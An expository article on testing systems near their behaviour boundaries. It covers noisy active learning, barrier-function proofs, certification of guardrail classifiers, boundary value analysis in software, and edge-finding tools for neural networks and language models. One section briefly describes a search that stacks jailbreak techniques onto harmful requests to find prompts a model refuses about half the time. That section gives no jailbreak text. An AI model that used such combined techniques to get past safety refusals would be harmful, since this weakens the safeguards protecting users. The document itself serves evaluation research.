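In a binary search, one wrong label permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of ten correct ones in a row is 35%. When the errors are independent, a modest number of repeated labels greatly reduces this risk. Taking a majority vote of seven labels at each step gives a 97% chance that all ten steps are right, for a total of 70 labels.

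Noise that gets worse towards the edge requires far more labels. Where 90% of labellers would call an item forbidden, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Where only 51% would, it takes about 6,800 labels to tell with 95% confidence whether most labellers would call the item forbidden. A learner that keeps moving towards the edge meets more of these closely split items. Dasgupta makes the same point about simulations with noise near the boundary, where the region of disagreement becomes noisier as it shrinks.

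In general, the saving is a constant factor rather than exponential. Let ν be the error rate of the best available classifier, and suppose the goal is to come within ε of it. Random sampling needs on the order of dν/ε² labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proves that, for some distributions, any active learner needs at least on the order of dν²/ε², so it can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/ν. With ν = 10% and ε = 1%, that is a factor of ten, from about 1,000d labels to 100d.

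In the construction behind this bound, most of the data sits on a single item whose label is obvious at once, and the rest is spread over items with noisy labels. An active learner saves labels by no longer requesting them for the obvious item, but it still needs repeated labels for the noisy ones.

For about two decades, nobody knew whether every class of classifiers allows this saving, because earlier bounds also contained a factor such as θ that could cancel it. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that every class does. Concentrating checks near the edge therefore still helps when labels are noisy, though much less than it does in binary search.

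The security experts behind *CyberDualEval* gave opposite verdicts in 17.6% of comparisons. If they erred independently and at the same rate, each would be wrong about 10% of the time. At that error rate, the saving in the leading term would be about tenfold, compared with 300-fold for the single cut-off with perfect labels.

### A learner that stops looking

So far the learner has kept track of every classifier that might still be right, but many practical methods keep only one. Uncertainty sampling, for example, labels a few random items, fits a classifier, labels the item on which that classifier is least sure, and repeats. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, describe a case in which this procedure settles on the wrong answer however many labels it gets.

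Their data lie in four groups along a line, and the classifier has to be a single cut-off. Read as a guardrail that blocks everything to the right of the cut-off, the example looks like this:

| Items, from left to right | Share | Correct verdict | Cut-off found | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45% | allow | allow | allow |
| Group 2 | 5% | block | allow | block |
| Group 3, left half | 2.5% | allow | allow | block |
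| Group 3, right half | 2.5% | block | block | block |
| Group 4 | 45% | block | block | block |
| Total errors | | | 5% | 2.5% |

A small random starting sample will probably come from the two large groups, so the first cut-off falls between them, in group 3. The items nearest the cut-off are also in group 3, so all later labels come from there and the cut-off converges on the middle of that group. The learner never labels anything in group 2, because the classifier gives those items a high probability of being allowed. Its final error rate is twice the best achievable.

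Ten random labels at the start would miss group 2 60% of the time, while 59 would miss it only 5% of the time. For a group that makes up a thousandth of the items, it would again take about 3,000 labels to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Random checks away from the edge therefore help protect against missing a region, but smaller regions require more of them.

The learner that keeps all surviving candidates avoids the trap. After labels from groups 1 and 4, every cut-off between them is still possible, so the candidates classify group 2 differently and the learner will request a label from it. Dasgupta and Hsu propose another remedy that first sorts the unlabelled items into nested clusters. The learner then obtains labels for random items within each cluster, divides the clusters whose labels are mixed, and gradually stops sampling those that look pure. If the data fall into m nearly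 pure clusters, a number of labels roughly proportional to m is enough.

Their method can also sample difficult regions too heavily. Suppose half the items are in a cluster where 5% of the labels differ from the majority, and the other half are in a cluster where the labels are split evenly. The learner samples the mixed cluster ten times as often. If no further division can separate the labels in the mixed cluster, but dividing the other cluster would remove all its errors, simple random sampling does better.

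### How far one test reaches

A different kind of saving comes from assuming that a checker's score cannot change abruptly. Suppose that moving an item by a distance of 1 changes its score t by at most L. Then for any two items x and x′,

|t(x) − t(x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If x has a margin of m, an item with the opposite verdict must have a score that differs by at least m, and so it must be at least m/L away. A single test at x therefore vouches for everything closer than m/L. With a threshold of 0.5 and L = 2, a score of 0.1 vouches for everything within 0.2, while a score of 0.48 vouches only for what lies within 0.01. (This concerns the checker's verdict, which may differ from the policy's.)

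To see how much this saves, take a square with sides of length 1 and a straight edge down the middle. A uniform grid with cells of side 0.01 has 10,000 cells. Now let the cells shrink as they get closer to the edge:

- At distances between 1/4 and 1/2, cells of side 1/4 are small enough, and four of them fill the strip on each side of the edge.
- Between 1/8 and 1/4, it takes eight cells of side 1/8 on each side.
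- The pattern continues down to cells of side 1/128, for a total of 2 × (4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128) = 504.
- The last strip, 1/128 wide on each side of the edge, takes another 256 cells of side 1/128.

That makes 760 cells in all, although the smallest are finer than those of the uniform grid. One test at the centre of each of the 504 cells is enough if the margin grows at least half as fast as L allows. The centre of a cell of side s is 1.5s from the edge, so the test covers a radius of at least 0.75s, which includes the corners, 0.71s away. These 504 tests settle 98.4% of the square and leave only the strip along the edge.

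Concentrating checks near the edge saves one dimension, because cells along the edge make up most of the cells that need checking, and an edge has one dimension fewer than the space it divides.

| Numbers describing each item | Cells of side 0.01 | Cells along a flat edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 10^38 |

With 20 dimensions, a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 3 × 10^21 years to cover the edge, or about 300 years if the cells had sides of 0.1. Both figures are too low, because the corners of a 20-dimensional cell are so far from its centre that one test at the centre no longer covers them.

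Yet the earlier calculation for a flat surface in 20 dimensions came to about 200 labels. The edge was known to be flat, so a modest number of points determined all of it, whereas a covering has to allow for an edge that might bend anywhere. Knowing the shape of the edge saves far more checking than knowing roughly where it is. Search methods for behaviour edges do not attempt a complete covering. Bayesian safety validation, a method for estimating failure rates, combines tests near the edge with tests in unexplored areas.

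### When checking the edge proves the rest

For some systems, a proof about the edge alone guarantees safety everywhere inside it. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the underlying theorem in 1942. Let x be the state of a system that moves continuously according to dx/dt = f(x), and let the permitted region consist of all states with h(x) ≥ 0, so that the edge is where h(x) = 0. A system that starts inside will stay inside if, at every point on the edge,

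∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, so the condition means that motion on the edge never points outward. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, chiefly that each state has only one possible future and that h does not flatten out at the edge. The interior needs no checking, because a continuous path cannot leave without crossing the edge.

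Consider a water tank 1 metre deep. If x is the water level, then h(x) = 1 − x, and the tank never overflows as long as the level cannot rise when it stands at exactly 1 metre. Real pumps take time to respond, so engineers often impose a stricter condition that also applies inside the region:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h, for some positive constant α.

A function h that meets this condition is a barrier function. The system has to slow down as it approaches the edge. With α = 0.5 per minute, the water may rise by up to 10 centimetres a minute when 20 centimetres remain, but by only 1 centimetre a minute when 2 remain.

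The edge in the proof may differ from the one in the policy. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If the policy forbids hitting a wall, a car 10 metres from the wall at that speed has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop in time. The proof works only for a smaller region that leaves out such states. At 20 metres per second, the edge of that region is 40 metres from the wall.

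A system that moves in steps can also jump over an edge. For example, one purchase can take a spending agent's total from below its $10,000 limit to above it. If no single purchase can exceed $500, only purchases made after the total passes $9,500 need checking, since no earlier purchase can break the limit. In general, the band that needs checking is as wide as the largest possible step. Without a cap on single purchases, every purchase needs a check.

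A language model that acts as an agent is closer to the uncapped case, because one command can delete a database in the middle of routine work. A developer can restore something like a cap by restricting what each command can do. Nagumo's condition still has to hold at every point on the edge. Engineers can derive it for a tank or a car from the equations of motion, but no comparably simple equations describe which command a language model will issue next or what that command will do.

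### Certifying a guardrail from its worst point

The last layer of a guardrail classifier is simple enough for an exact proof. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use the fact that many such classifiers first turn a text into a list of d numbers, its activations, and then compute a score

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b),

where the weights w and the constant b are fixed and σ is an increasing function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They collect the activations of known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, the classifier provably blocks anything whose activations fall inside.

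Only the point with the lowest score in the box needs checking. At that point, each coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Suppose there are two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, b is zero, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1.5 in the second. The lowest score is at (1, 1.5), where the weighted sum is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the whole box is certified. If the second coordinate could go up to 3, the lowest score would be 0.27, and the box would not be certified.

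Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 harmful prompts in a dataset of toxic language. They tried one box around all the prompts and separate boxes around clusters of similar prompts. Every configuration contained a counterexample, a point inside a box that scored below the threshold.

A counterexample of this kind is a list of activations that nobody can convert back into text, and it might not correspond to any text. Kezins and colleagues also scored the prompts they had built the boxes from, and some scored well below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for the BERT classifier, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Any box that encloses such a prompt must fail, so for the single boxes the certificate added nothing to the prompt scores. The low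 scores are the more important finding because they are misses by wide margins.

In ordinary testing on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the Llama classifier had caught every harmful one and was right 98.5% of the time overall. But catching all 100 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence), or 300 misses in 10,000 harmful prompts.

A successful certificate would also have had limited coverage. In a separate trial, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 of the harmful prompts and tested whether they contained the activations of the remaining 100. The single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23%. Much of this is due to the large number of coordinates. The chance that a new prompt falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones on any given coordinate is about one in 5,000, but Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates. If these were independent,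 more than half of new prompts would fall outside the range on at least one.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a looser guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful activations and calculated how much of each fitted distribution scored above the threshold. The figures were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the classifier then also blocked 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, so their accuracy for actual harmful activations depends on how well the distributions fit.

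The proof covers only the last layer and does not show where the earlier layers will place a new harmful prompt. A proof that started from the text would need a workable definition of which texts count as close in meaning, and Kezins and colleagues describe that as an open problem.

### What has to hold

The savings and proofs above rest on four assumptions. Not every result needs all four, but language models do poorly on each of them.

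- Smoothness. A covering needs a score that changes gradually, and Nagumo's theorem needs a state that moves continuously. Language models lack this at the level of text, where one added phrase can reverse a verdict. The last layer of a classifier is smooth, but closeness there does not guarantee closeness in meaning.
- A known edge. Binary search needs to know that there is a single crossing, the fast methods for many dimensions need to know the edge's shape, and a barrier proof needs a formula for it. A spending limit provides all of this. For harmful content, developers have written policies and examples, and neither gives them a formula.
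- No isolated pockets. Dasgupta's lower bound applies to any hidden region, however sophisticated the search. Language models and their guardrails cannot be presumed free of such regions: the Llama classifier gave a known harmful prompt a score of 0.003 when its threshold was 0.80.
- Little noise. Wrong labels reduce an exponential saving to a constant factor, and they do most damage when they cluster at the edge. This assumption holds for tasks with a checkable answer, such as whether a payment exceeded its limit. It fails for dual-use requests, on which qualified experts disagree.

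## What has boundary testing found in software and neural networks?

Ordinary programs often have explicitly specified limits, such as a maximum payment or the last valid day of a month. Software testers have long concentrated on these limits because they expect programmers to make more mistakes where a program has to start treating its inputs differently. They call this practice boundary value analysis.

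### Why testers try the limits

A programmer who implements a $10,000 spending limit has to choose between "less than" and "less than or equal to". If the limit is meant to allow exactly $10,000.00 and the programmer chooses "less than", the program wrongly refuses that total and handles every other total correctly. Testing $9,999.99, $10,000.00 and $10,000.01 finds the mistake immediately, while each test of a random total between $0 and $20,000, to the cent, has about a one in two million chance of finding it.

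Mistakes away from the limits are often easier to find. If the programmer types 1,000 instead of 10,000, the program wrongly refuses 45% of those totals, and a handful of random tests will almost certainly reveal the mistake. So tests at the limits would be useful even if mistakes were no more common there, because other tests rarely reach the limits.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) lists five values to try for a number with a minimum and a maximum: the minimum, the value just above it, an ordinary value, the value just below the maximum, and the maximum. Two such numbers give 25 combinations and ten give nearly ten million, so testers of larger programs have to choose which combinations to try.

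### Comparisons with random testing

Researchers disagreed for years about whether such methods beat picking inputs at random. In partition testing, a tester divides the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tries a few from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that this had little advantage over random sampling.

*An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing* (Reid, 1997) compared the three methods on about 20,000 lines of code from a working avionics system. Reid used existing fault reports to work out which inputs would trigger each fault. He then considered every set of tests that each method allowed, so the results didn't depend on which set a tester happened to choose. For example, if a method permits any value from a range and a fifth of those values trigger the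 fault, one test has a 0.2 chance of detecting it.

In the first results, boundary value analysis had an average detection rate of 0.79, compared with 0.33 for partition testing. Reid later found that three of the faults had survived the developers' own tests only because the test software had set some variables incorrectly. The corrected comparison, summarised in *Software Component Testing* (Reid, 1997), leaves out those three faults and adds several methods based on the structure of the code.

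| Method | Average chance of detecting a fault | Tests per module |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary value analysis | 0.75 | 13.7 |
| Partition testing | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| Best method based on code structure | 0.17 | 4.7 |
| Random testing | above 0.17 | 6 |
| Random testing | 0.75 | over 50,000 |

Partition testing did no better than random testing here either, which agrees with Hamlet and Taylor, so the advantage of boundary value analysis came from testing at the limits. If every fault had been equally easy to hit at random, about 45 random tests would have matched boundary value analysis, rather than 50,000. Some faults must therefore have affected a large share of inputs and others almost none, and boundary value analysis evidently caught many that random tests would hardly ever reach.

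The size of the advantage may not carry over to other programs. Reid studied a single system, and its developers had already run tests covering every branch of the code, so the faults such tests find easily were gone. Boundary value analysis also missed a quarter of the remaining faults on average, and Reid notes that it would always have missed some of them.

In a later comparison, *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, Roper, Wood and Miller had 47 students look for faults in small programs. Partition testing combined with boundary value analysis was about as effective as reading the code or testing its branches, but the experiment did not include random testing. Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues report in *Finding Faults* that random testing finds more faults when it also tries limit values, without taking longer to run. In another comparison, reviewed by Dobslaw, Feldt and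 de Oliveira Neto (2022) in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, the best of several strategies put half its tests on the boundaries and half inside the groups. These last two results support adding tests at the limits to a broader set, but not testing only there.

### Finding the boundaries automatically

A tester can try the limits only after identifying them, and many programs have no complete specification. Dobslaw and colleagues therefore built a tool that searches for boundaries by running the program. It looks for two inputs, a and b, that are close together but produce very different outputs, and scores each pair by

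(distance between the outputs) / (distance between a and b).

One test program converts a byte count into readable text. It turns 99,949 into "99.9 kB" and 99,950 into "100.0 kB". The tool measures the distance between outputs by their difference in length. These two differ by one character, so the pair scores 1. The pair 99,949 and 99,951 scores 0.5, because the inputs are twice as far apart. The pair 99,948 and 99,949 scores zero, because both give "99.9 kB".

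The tool first picks a random starting input, using a method that avoids favouring very large numbers. It then applies one of two searches:

- Local Neighbour Search adds 1 to each input number, then subtracts 1, and compares the outputs. From 50,000 bytes it would try 49,999 and 50,001, get "50.0 kB" each time and find no boundary.
- Boundary Crossing Search picks one input number and a direction, and takes larger and larger steps until the output changes in length. It then narrows the gap by binary search. Going up from 50,000, it would overshoot and then close in on 99,949 and 99,950.

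Finally, the tool groups similar pairs so a tester can look at a few examples from each. Dobslaw and colleagues ran each search ten times, for ten minutes each time, on four small programs. The table gives the average number of boundary pairs and groups per run.

| Program | Pairs, Local Neighbour | Pairs, Boundary Crossing | Groups, Local Neighbour | Groups, Boundary Crossing | Groups found in any run |
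|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte counts | 12 | 57 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Body mass index, category | 8,233 | 1,399 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 15 |
| Body mass index, value | 27,581 | 2,959 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Calendar dates | 4,352 | 897 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11 |

A large number of pairs can be misleading. For calendar dates, Local Neighbour Search found nearly five times as many pairs as Boundary Crossing Search but fewer kinds of boundary. Thousands of the Local Neighbour Search pairs showed much the same change, such as from an invalid day 0 to a valid day 1.

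Some of the boundaries would have surprised the programmers. The body mass program classified a person 1 centimetre tall as underweight at 0 kilograms and severely obese at 1 kilogram. The date program accepted a year above 757 trillion and returned a date whose month had 16 digits. The byte counter crashed just past 1,000 exabytes because it had no name for the next unit. The tool also exposed a mistake in the researchers' own code, which divided by zero when the height was zero.

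These are behaviour edges, and a person still has to compare them with what the program should do. Dobslaw and colleagues had no formal specifications for the four programs, so they could not strictly call any of the results faults. A surprising boundary may be a reason to correct the program, clarify the specification, or just add a test.

Dobslaw and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to judge how complete a set of boundaries their method finds. The last column of the table counts only groups found in at least one run, so it leaves out any boundary that every run missed. A search that compares only the length of outputs would also miss the boundary between "allow" and "block" in a checker that gives those two answers, because both words have five letters.

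### The frontier of a neural network

*Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (2025) points out that boundary value analysis works poorly when inputs have little structure or the boundaries are ambiguous. Images have both problems. An image of a handwritten 5 has no maximum value beyond which it becomes a 6, and nobody can specify exactly where the change occurs.

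In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) search for pairs of similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it gets wrong. Their tool, DeepJanus, represents a digit as a set of curves and a road as a line through a series of points. It bends these shapes a little at a time, which keeps them more realistic than changing individual pixels would.

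DeepJanus starts with inputs that the network handles correctly, makes two copies of each, and slightly alters one copy. It then scores the network's performance on both copies, with a positive score if the network behaves correctly and a negative score if it fails. For digits, the score is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. For driving, it is half the width of the lane minus the car's greatest distance from the centre.

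DeepJanus multiplies the two scores. If exactly one copy fails, the product is negative and the pair straddles the frontier. If both succeed or both fail, the product is positive, and the search prefers pairs that bring it closer to zero. At the same time, it tries to maximise

(distance to the nearest saved pair) − k · (distance between the two copies),

where k is a constant. The first term spreads the pairs along the frontier and the second keeps the members of each pair alike. Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.1 for digits and 0.01 for roads, which gave much more weight to spreading out. A new pair that is too similar to a saved one replaces it only if its own members are closer together. The process then repeats with further small changes, for 4,000 rounds with digits and 100 with roads.

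Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each network. The good digit classifier was right on 99.1% of ordinary test images, and the poor one on 84.3%. For each classifier, they showed people 90 images that it had misclassified at its frontier. People read 82 of the poor classifier's images correctly and 69 of the good one's, so most failures even at the good classifier's frontier were on digits that people could read. People were much less confident about the good classifier's images, even when they read them correctly.

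For driving, the poor network was trained on one wavy road and the good one on 30 varied roads. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum in American guidelines for a speed of 15 miles per hour. The poor network left its lane on 56 valid roads out of the 229 at its frontier. The good network left its lane on one valid road out of 142, and the radius of that road's tightest bend was less than five inches above the minimum.

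These results identify valid inputs that fail and give some idea of how far the conditions are from normal use, but they don't give a failure rate. DeepJanus selected the 229 roads because they were close to failure, so finding 56 valid ones doesn't mean that the car would leave its lane on a quarter of real roads. Estimating that rate requires knowing how often the car would encounter similar roads in normal use.

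The distance to the frontier is a poor substitute for a failure rate. Riccio and Tonella measured how far, on average, the misclassified digits were from a clearly printed version, and found 10.6 for the good classifier and 10.3 for the poor one. The poor classifier made almost 18 times as many errors on ordinary images, but its frontier was less than 3% closer. For roads, the corresponding distances were 57.2 and 55.6, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.093).

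Riccio and Tonella also ran DLFuzz, a tool that alters individual pixels, on the digit classifiers. (It could not test the car in motion, since it changes only single images.) The failures it found were closer to the printed digit than DeepJanus's, at an average distance of about 9.9 for the good classifier and 10.0 for the poor one, a difference that was not significant. Riccio and Tonella count DeepJanus's larger distances as evidence that it explores the frontier more thoroughly, which is plausible because DeepJanus deliberately spreads out its pairs. But the comparison also shows that the distance to failure depends on which changes a tester permits, since DLFuzz's closer failures were on images that looked blurred and noisy rather than handwritten.

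Neither tool can rule out an isolated failure elsewhere. DeepJanus could in principle find a pair of inputs at the edge of a small region of failures, but its search would first have to reach that region from one of the starting inputs.

### Aiming between two classes

DeepJanus accepts any change from a correct answer to a wrong one. Mimicry, a tool by Weißl and colleagues, instead targets the edge between two particular classes. It starts with an image and finds the classifier's second most likely class for it. If the image shows a 5 and the second most likely class is 6, Mimicry generates a typical 6 and blends some of its features into the 5.

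The blending takes place inside an image generator that describes a picture in layers. The early layers control overall shape, the middle ones texture and detail, and the last ones mostly colour. For each layer, Mimicry computes

κ · (original image's values) + (1 − κ) · (target image's values),

and searches for values of κ that make the classifier equally confident in both classes. The target can change on the way if another class turns out to be closer.

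Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and with Sinvad, which adds random changes to a simpler image generator. Each tool could query the classifier up to 15,000 times for each boundary image. One measure was how often the resulting image no longer lay at an edge of the original class. On photographs of house numbers, the rate was 1% for Mimicry, 23% for Sinvad and 28% for DeepJanus. On ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was 7% for Mimicry and 59% for Sinvad, while DeepJanus had no suitable way to represent the pictures. Mimicry was slower, taking about 79 seconds per 15,000 queries on handwritten digits, compared with 3 for Sinvad.

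A classifier that is evenly divided on an image may be behaving sensibly if the image looks like something between, say, a 5 and a 6. People saw the original digit in 46% of Mimicry's handwritten images and the target digit in 42%. On ImageNet, people recognised either of the two classes in only 25% of Mimicry's images, so most had no clear correct answer against which to judge the classifier. Sinvad did slightly better, at 31%, perhaps because it mostly blurred the original photographs and left them recognisable. Mimicry was good at finding the classifier's edge, but on complex pictures its results were little help in judging whether that edge was in the right place.

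### Searching for a language model's edge

Testers of language models can change the wording of a request instead of the shape of a digit. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LEST, a tool that takes claims from a model's own documentation and finds benchmark prompts related to each one. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, refused a request for racist slurs, as its documentation would suggest. LEST then generates variations of such prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. If a variation keeps the intent but changes the response, it forms a pair with the original prompt that is similar to one of DeepJanus's pairs.

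*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models give unreliable answers when asked what change to an input would alter their decision. Testers therefore have to find the edge by running the model on changed inputs, which takes more work than asking it.

Unlike the digit classifiers, a language model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore define the boundary by probability and look for prompts that a model passes about half the time. Passing might mean refusing a harmful request or following an instruction correctly.

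Their search combines a plain request with up to three techniques that make it harder to pass. For harmful requests, they have 875 requests and 397 jailbreak techniques, which gives about nine billion combinations with three techniques each. If a prompt proves too easy, the search tends to add techniques, and if it proves too hard, it tends to use fewer. It also returns more often to requests and techniques that have worked before. A prompt with an estimated pass rate p earns a reward of

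1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|,

which is 1 when the model passes half the time and 0 when it always passes or always fails.

Wang and colleagues use these prompts to place models on a common scale of ability. They assume that the chance of passing depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the prompt's difficulty β:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

When the model's ability equals the prompt's difficulty, the model has a one in two chance of passing. Under this formula, one attempt at such a prompt provides about 25 times as much information about the model's ability as one attempt at a prompt it passes 99% of the time. Testing near the boundary is therefore an efficient way to measure ability, if the formula describes the model well.

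The same choices make the method unsuitable for finding the worst failures. A jailbreak that works every time has a pass rate of zero, so it earns no reward, and neither does a prompt that the model always handles safely. Wang and colleagues say that they are not looking for the prompts on which the model fails most often.

The formula also predicts that a model will rarely fail prompts that are easy for it. If a model's ability exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 5, it should fail only about once in 150 attempts. A model that refuses elaborate jailbreaks but always complies with one harmless-looking request would contradict this prediction. The standard set of prompts might not include that request, because Wang and colleagues keep a prompt only if at least one of nine reference models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. If all nine refused the request every time, the set would leave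 it out, and a new model that always complied could still receive a high score.

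## Can tests near the edge tell you how often a system fails?

A system fails far more often in tests near the edge than in normal use, so the raw failure rate from those tests is misleading. Testers can correct it if they know how common each kind of input is in normal use and have tested some of every kind that can fail.

Suppose 5% of the requests that a guardrail classifier receives are borderline, and it gets 30% of those wrong and 1% of the rest. Its true error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%. A tester then builds a test set of 500 borderline requests and 500 clear ones. The classifier makes about 150 errors on the borderline requests and 5 on the clear ones, for an error rate of 15.5%, more than six times the true rate.

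Importance weighting corrects the figure. As before, p(x) is how often input x occurs in real use. Let q(x) now be the chance that the tester picks it, and f(x) = 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. After n tests,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Borderline requests make up 5% of real traffic and 50% of the tests, so each has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Each clear request has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The 1,000 tests produced 150 failures on borderline requests and 5 on clear ones, so the estimated failure rate is (150 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9)/1,000 = 2.45%, which matches the rate in real traffic.

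An error on a clear request now counts 19 times as much as one on a borderline request, and the five errors on clear requests account for almost 40% of the estimate. If chance had produced two errors on clear requests instead of five, the estimate would have been 1.9%, and with eight it would have been 3.0%. Three more or fewer errors on borderline requests would have changed it by only 0.03 percentage points. If the tester had left out clear requests altogether, no weighting could have recovered their contribution, because the method works only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur in real use.

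### Mapping the failures

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) use test results to model where a system fails, then calculate the failure rate from that model. The model is a surrogate, a quick-to-run approximation that predicts the system's result on untested inputs. They use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs tend to give similar results. For each input x, it gives a predicted chance of failure, f̂(x), and an uncertainty, σ̂(x), which is small near tested inputs and grows with distance from them.

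Each round consists of three tests, one chosen by each of these rules, after which the surrogate is fitted again:

- Explore the uncertain: pick the input with the largest σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/αt).
- Refine the boundary: pick the input with the largest [f̂(x) · (1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 · σ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂ · (1 − f̂) peaks at 0.25 where the predicted chance of failure is one half, and drops to 0.09 where it is 10% or 90%.
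- Sample predicted failures: pick at random among the inputs that the surrogate expects to fail, favouring those that are common in real use.

Here t is the round number and α is a constant. The exponent makes the search start with common inputs and spread out later. With α = 1, an input that is a hundredth as common as another has its score multiplied by 0.01 in round 1, by 0.63 in round 10 and by 0.95 in round 100.

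To get the failure rate, Moss and colleagues lay a fine grid over the input space and compute

estimated failure rate = Σ p(x) · ĝ(x) / Σ p(x),

where ĝ(x) = 1 if the surrogate puts the chance of failure at x at one half or more, and 0 otherwise. (If a system can respond differently to the same input, they weight the actual test results instead.) The grid covers every kind of input, so the condition on q(x) holds automatically. But the failures now come from the surrogate's predictions, and a failure region that the tests never found counts as safe.

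Moss and colleagues tested how much each rule contributes on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely to occur than the other. They used 90 tests for every combination of rules and repeated each experiment five times. The relative error is the gap between the estimated and true failure rates, divided by the true rate.

| Rules used | Share of tests that failed | Relative error |
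|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 0.044 |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.937 |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.217 |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 0.185 |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 0.248 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 0.101 |
| All three | 30% | 0.036 |

Boundary refinement alone found many failures but gave an almost worthless estimate of the failure rate. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration, the rule tends to keep refining a single failure region. The resulting map agreed with the real system on 96% of the input space, but failures fill only about 4% of that space, so a map showing no failures would have scored about the same.

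Exploration alone did nearly as well as all three rules together, and with five repetitions the difference between 0.044 and 0.036 could be due to chance. The combination had a clearer advantage in finding failures that matter in practice, since the most likely failure it found was about eight times as probable in real use as the most likely one found by exploration alone.

In another experiment, boundary refinement worked well without the other two rules. With 300 tests, it traced the complicated outline of a failure region more closely than tests spread over the whole space, judging by the plots. All inputs were equally common, and the rule explores by itself until it finds a boundary to refine. Once it has found part of an outline, it can follow the rest, however winding, but this does not lead it to a separate failure region elsewhere.

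Spreading tests evenly also has a drawback when there are many tests, because most of them go to inputs whose results are already easy to predict. With 999 tests on the two squares, the three rules together had a relative error of 0.7%, compared with 17% to 27% for four ways of spreading the tests across the space.

### A runway detector

Moss and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway. To represent real use, they assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees and that detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer.

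The network failed 571 of the 999 tests (57%), but its estimated failure rate was 0.58%, about a hundredth of that. If the 999 tests had been drawn at random from the same operating distribution, about six would have failed. Six failures are enough to estimate the rate only to within about 40% either way (one standard error), and they would have revealed much less about when the network fails.

Nobody knows the network's true failure rate, so it is hard to judge how accurate the 0.58% estimate is. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating distribution. The problem also had only two input numbers, so a grid of 500 by 500 points was enough. A request to a language model can't be described so briefly, and it is unclear what a map of all requests would look like.

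### Making traffic more dangerous

Simulated driving has far more than two inputs, since each surrounding car can do something different at every moment. Crashes are also extremely rare. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) dealt with both problems by making the traffic around a self-driving car more dangerous. The other cars mostly drive as people do, but at selected moments a trained neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

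The weight of a test drive is the product of p/q over all its steps, where p is the probability of what happens at that step in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulation. If human drivers cut in at one opportunity in 10,000 and the simulated car cuts in at one in ten, each cut-in multiplies the drive's weight by 0.001.

On 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the hostile tests, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the hostile tests matched the rate in natural traffic within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 hostile drives, compared with 190 million drives in natural traffic.

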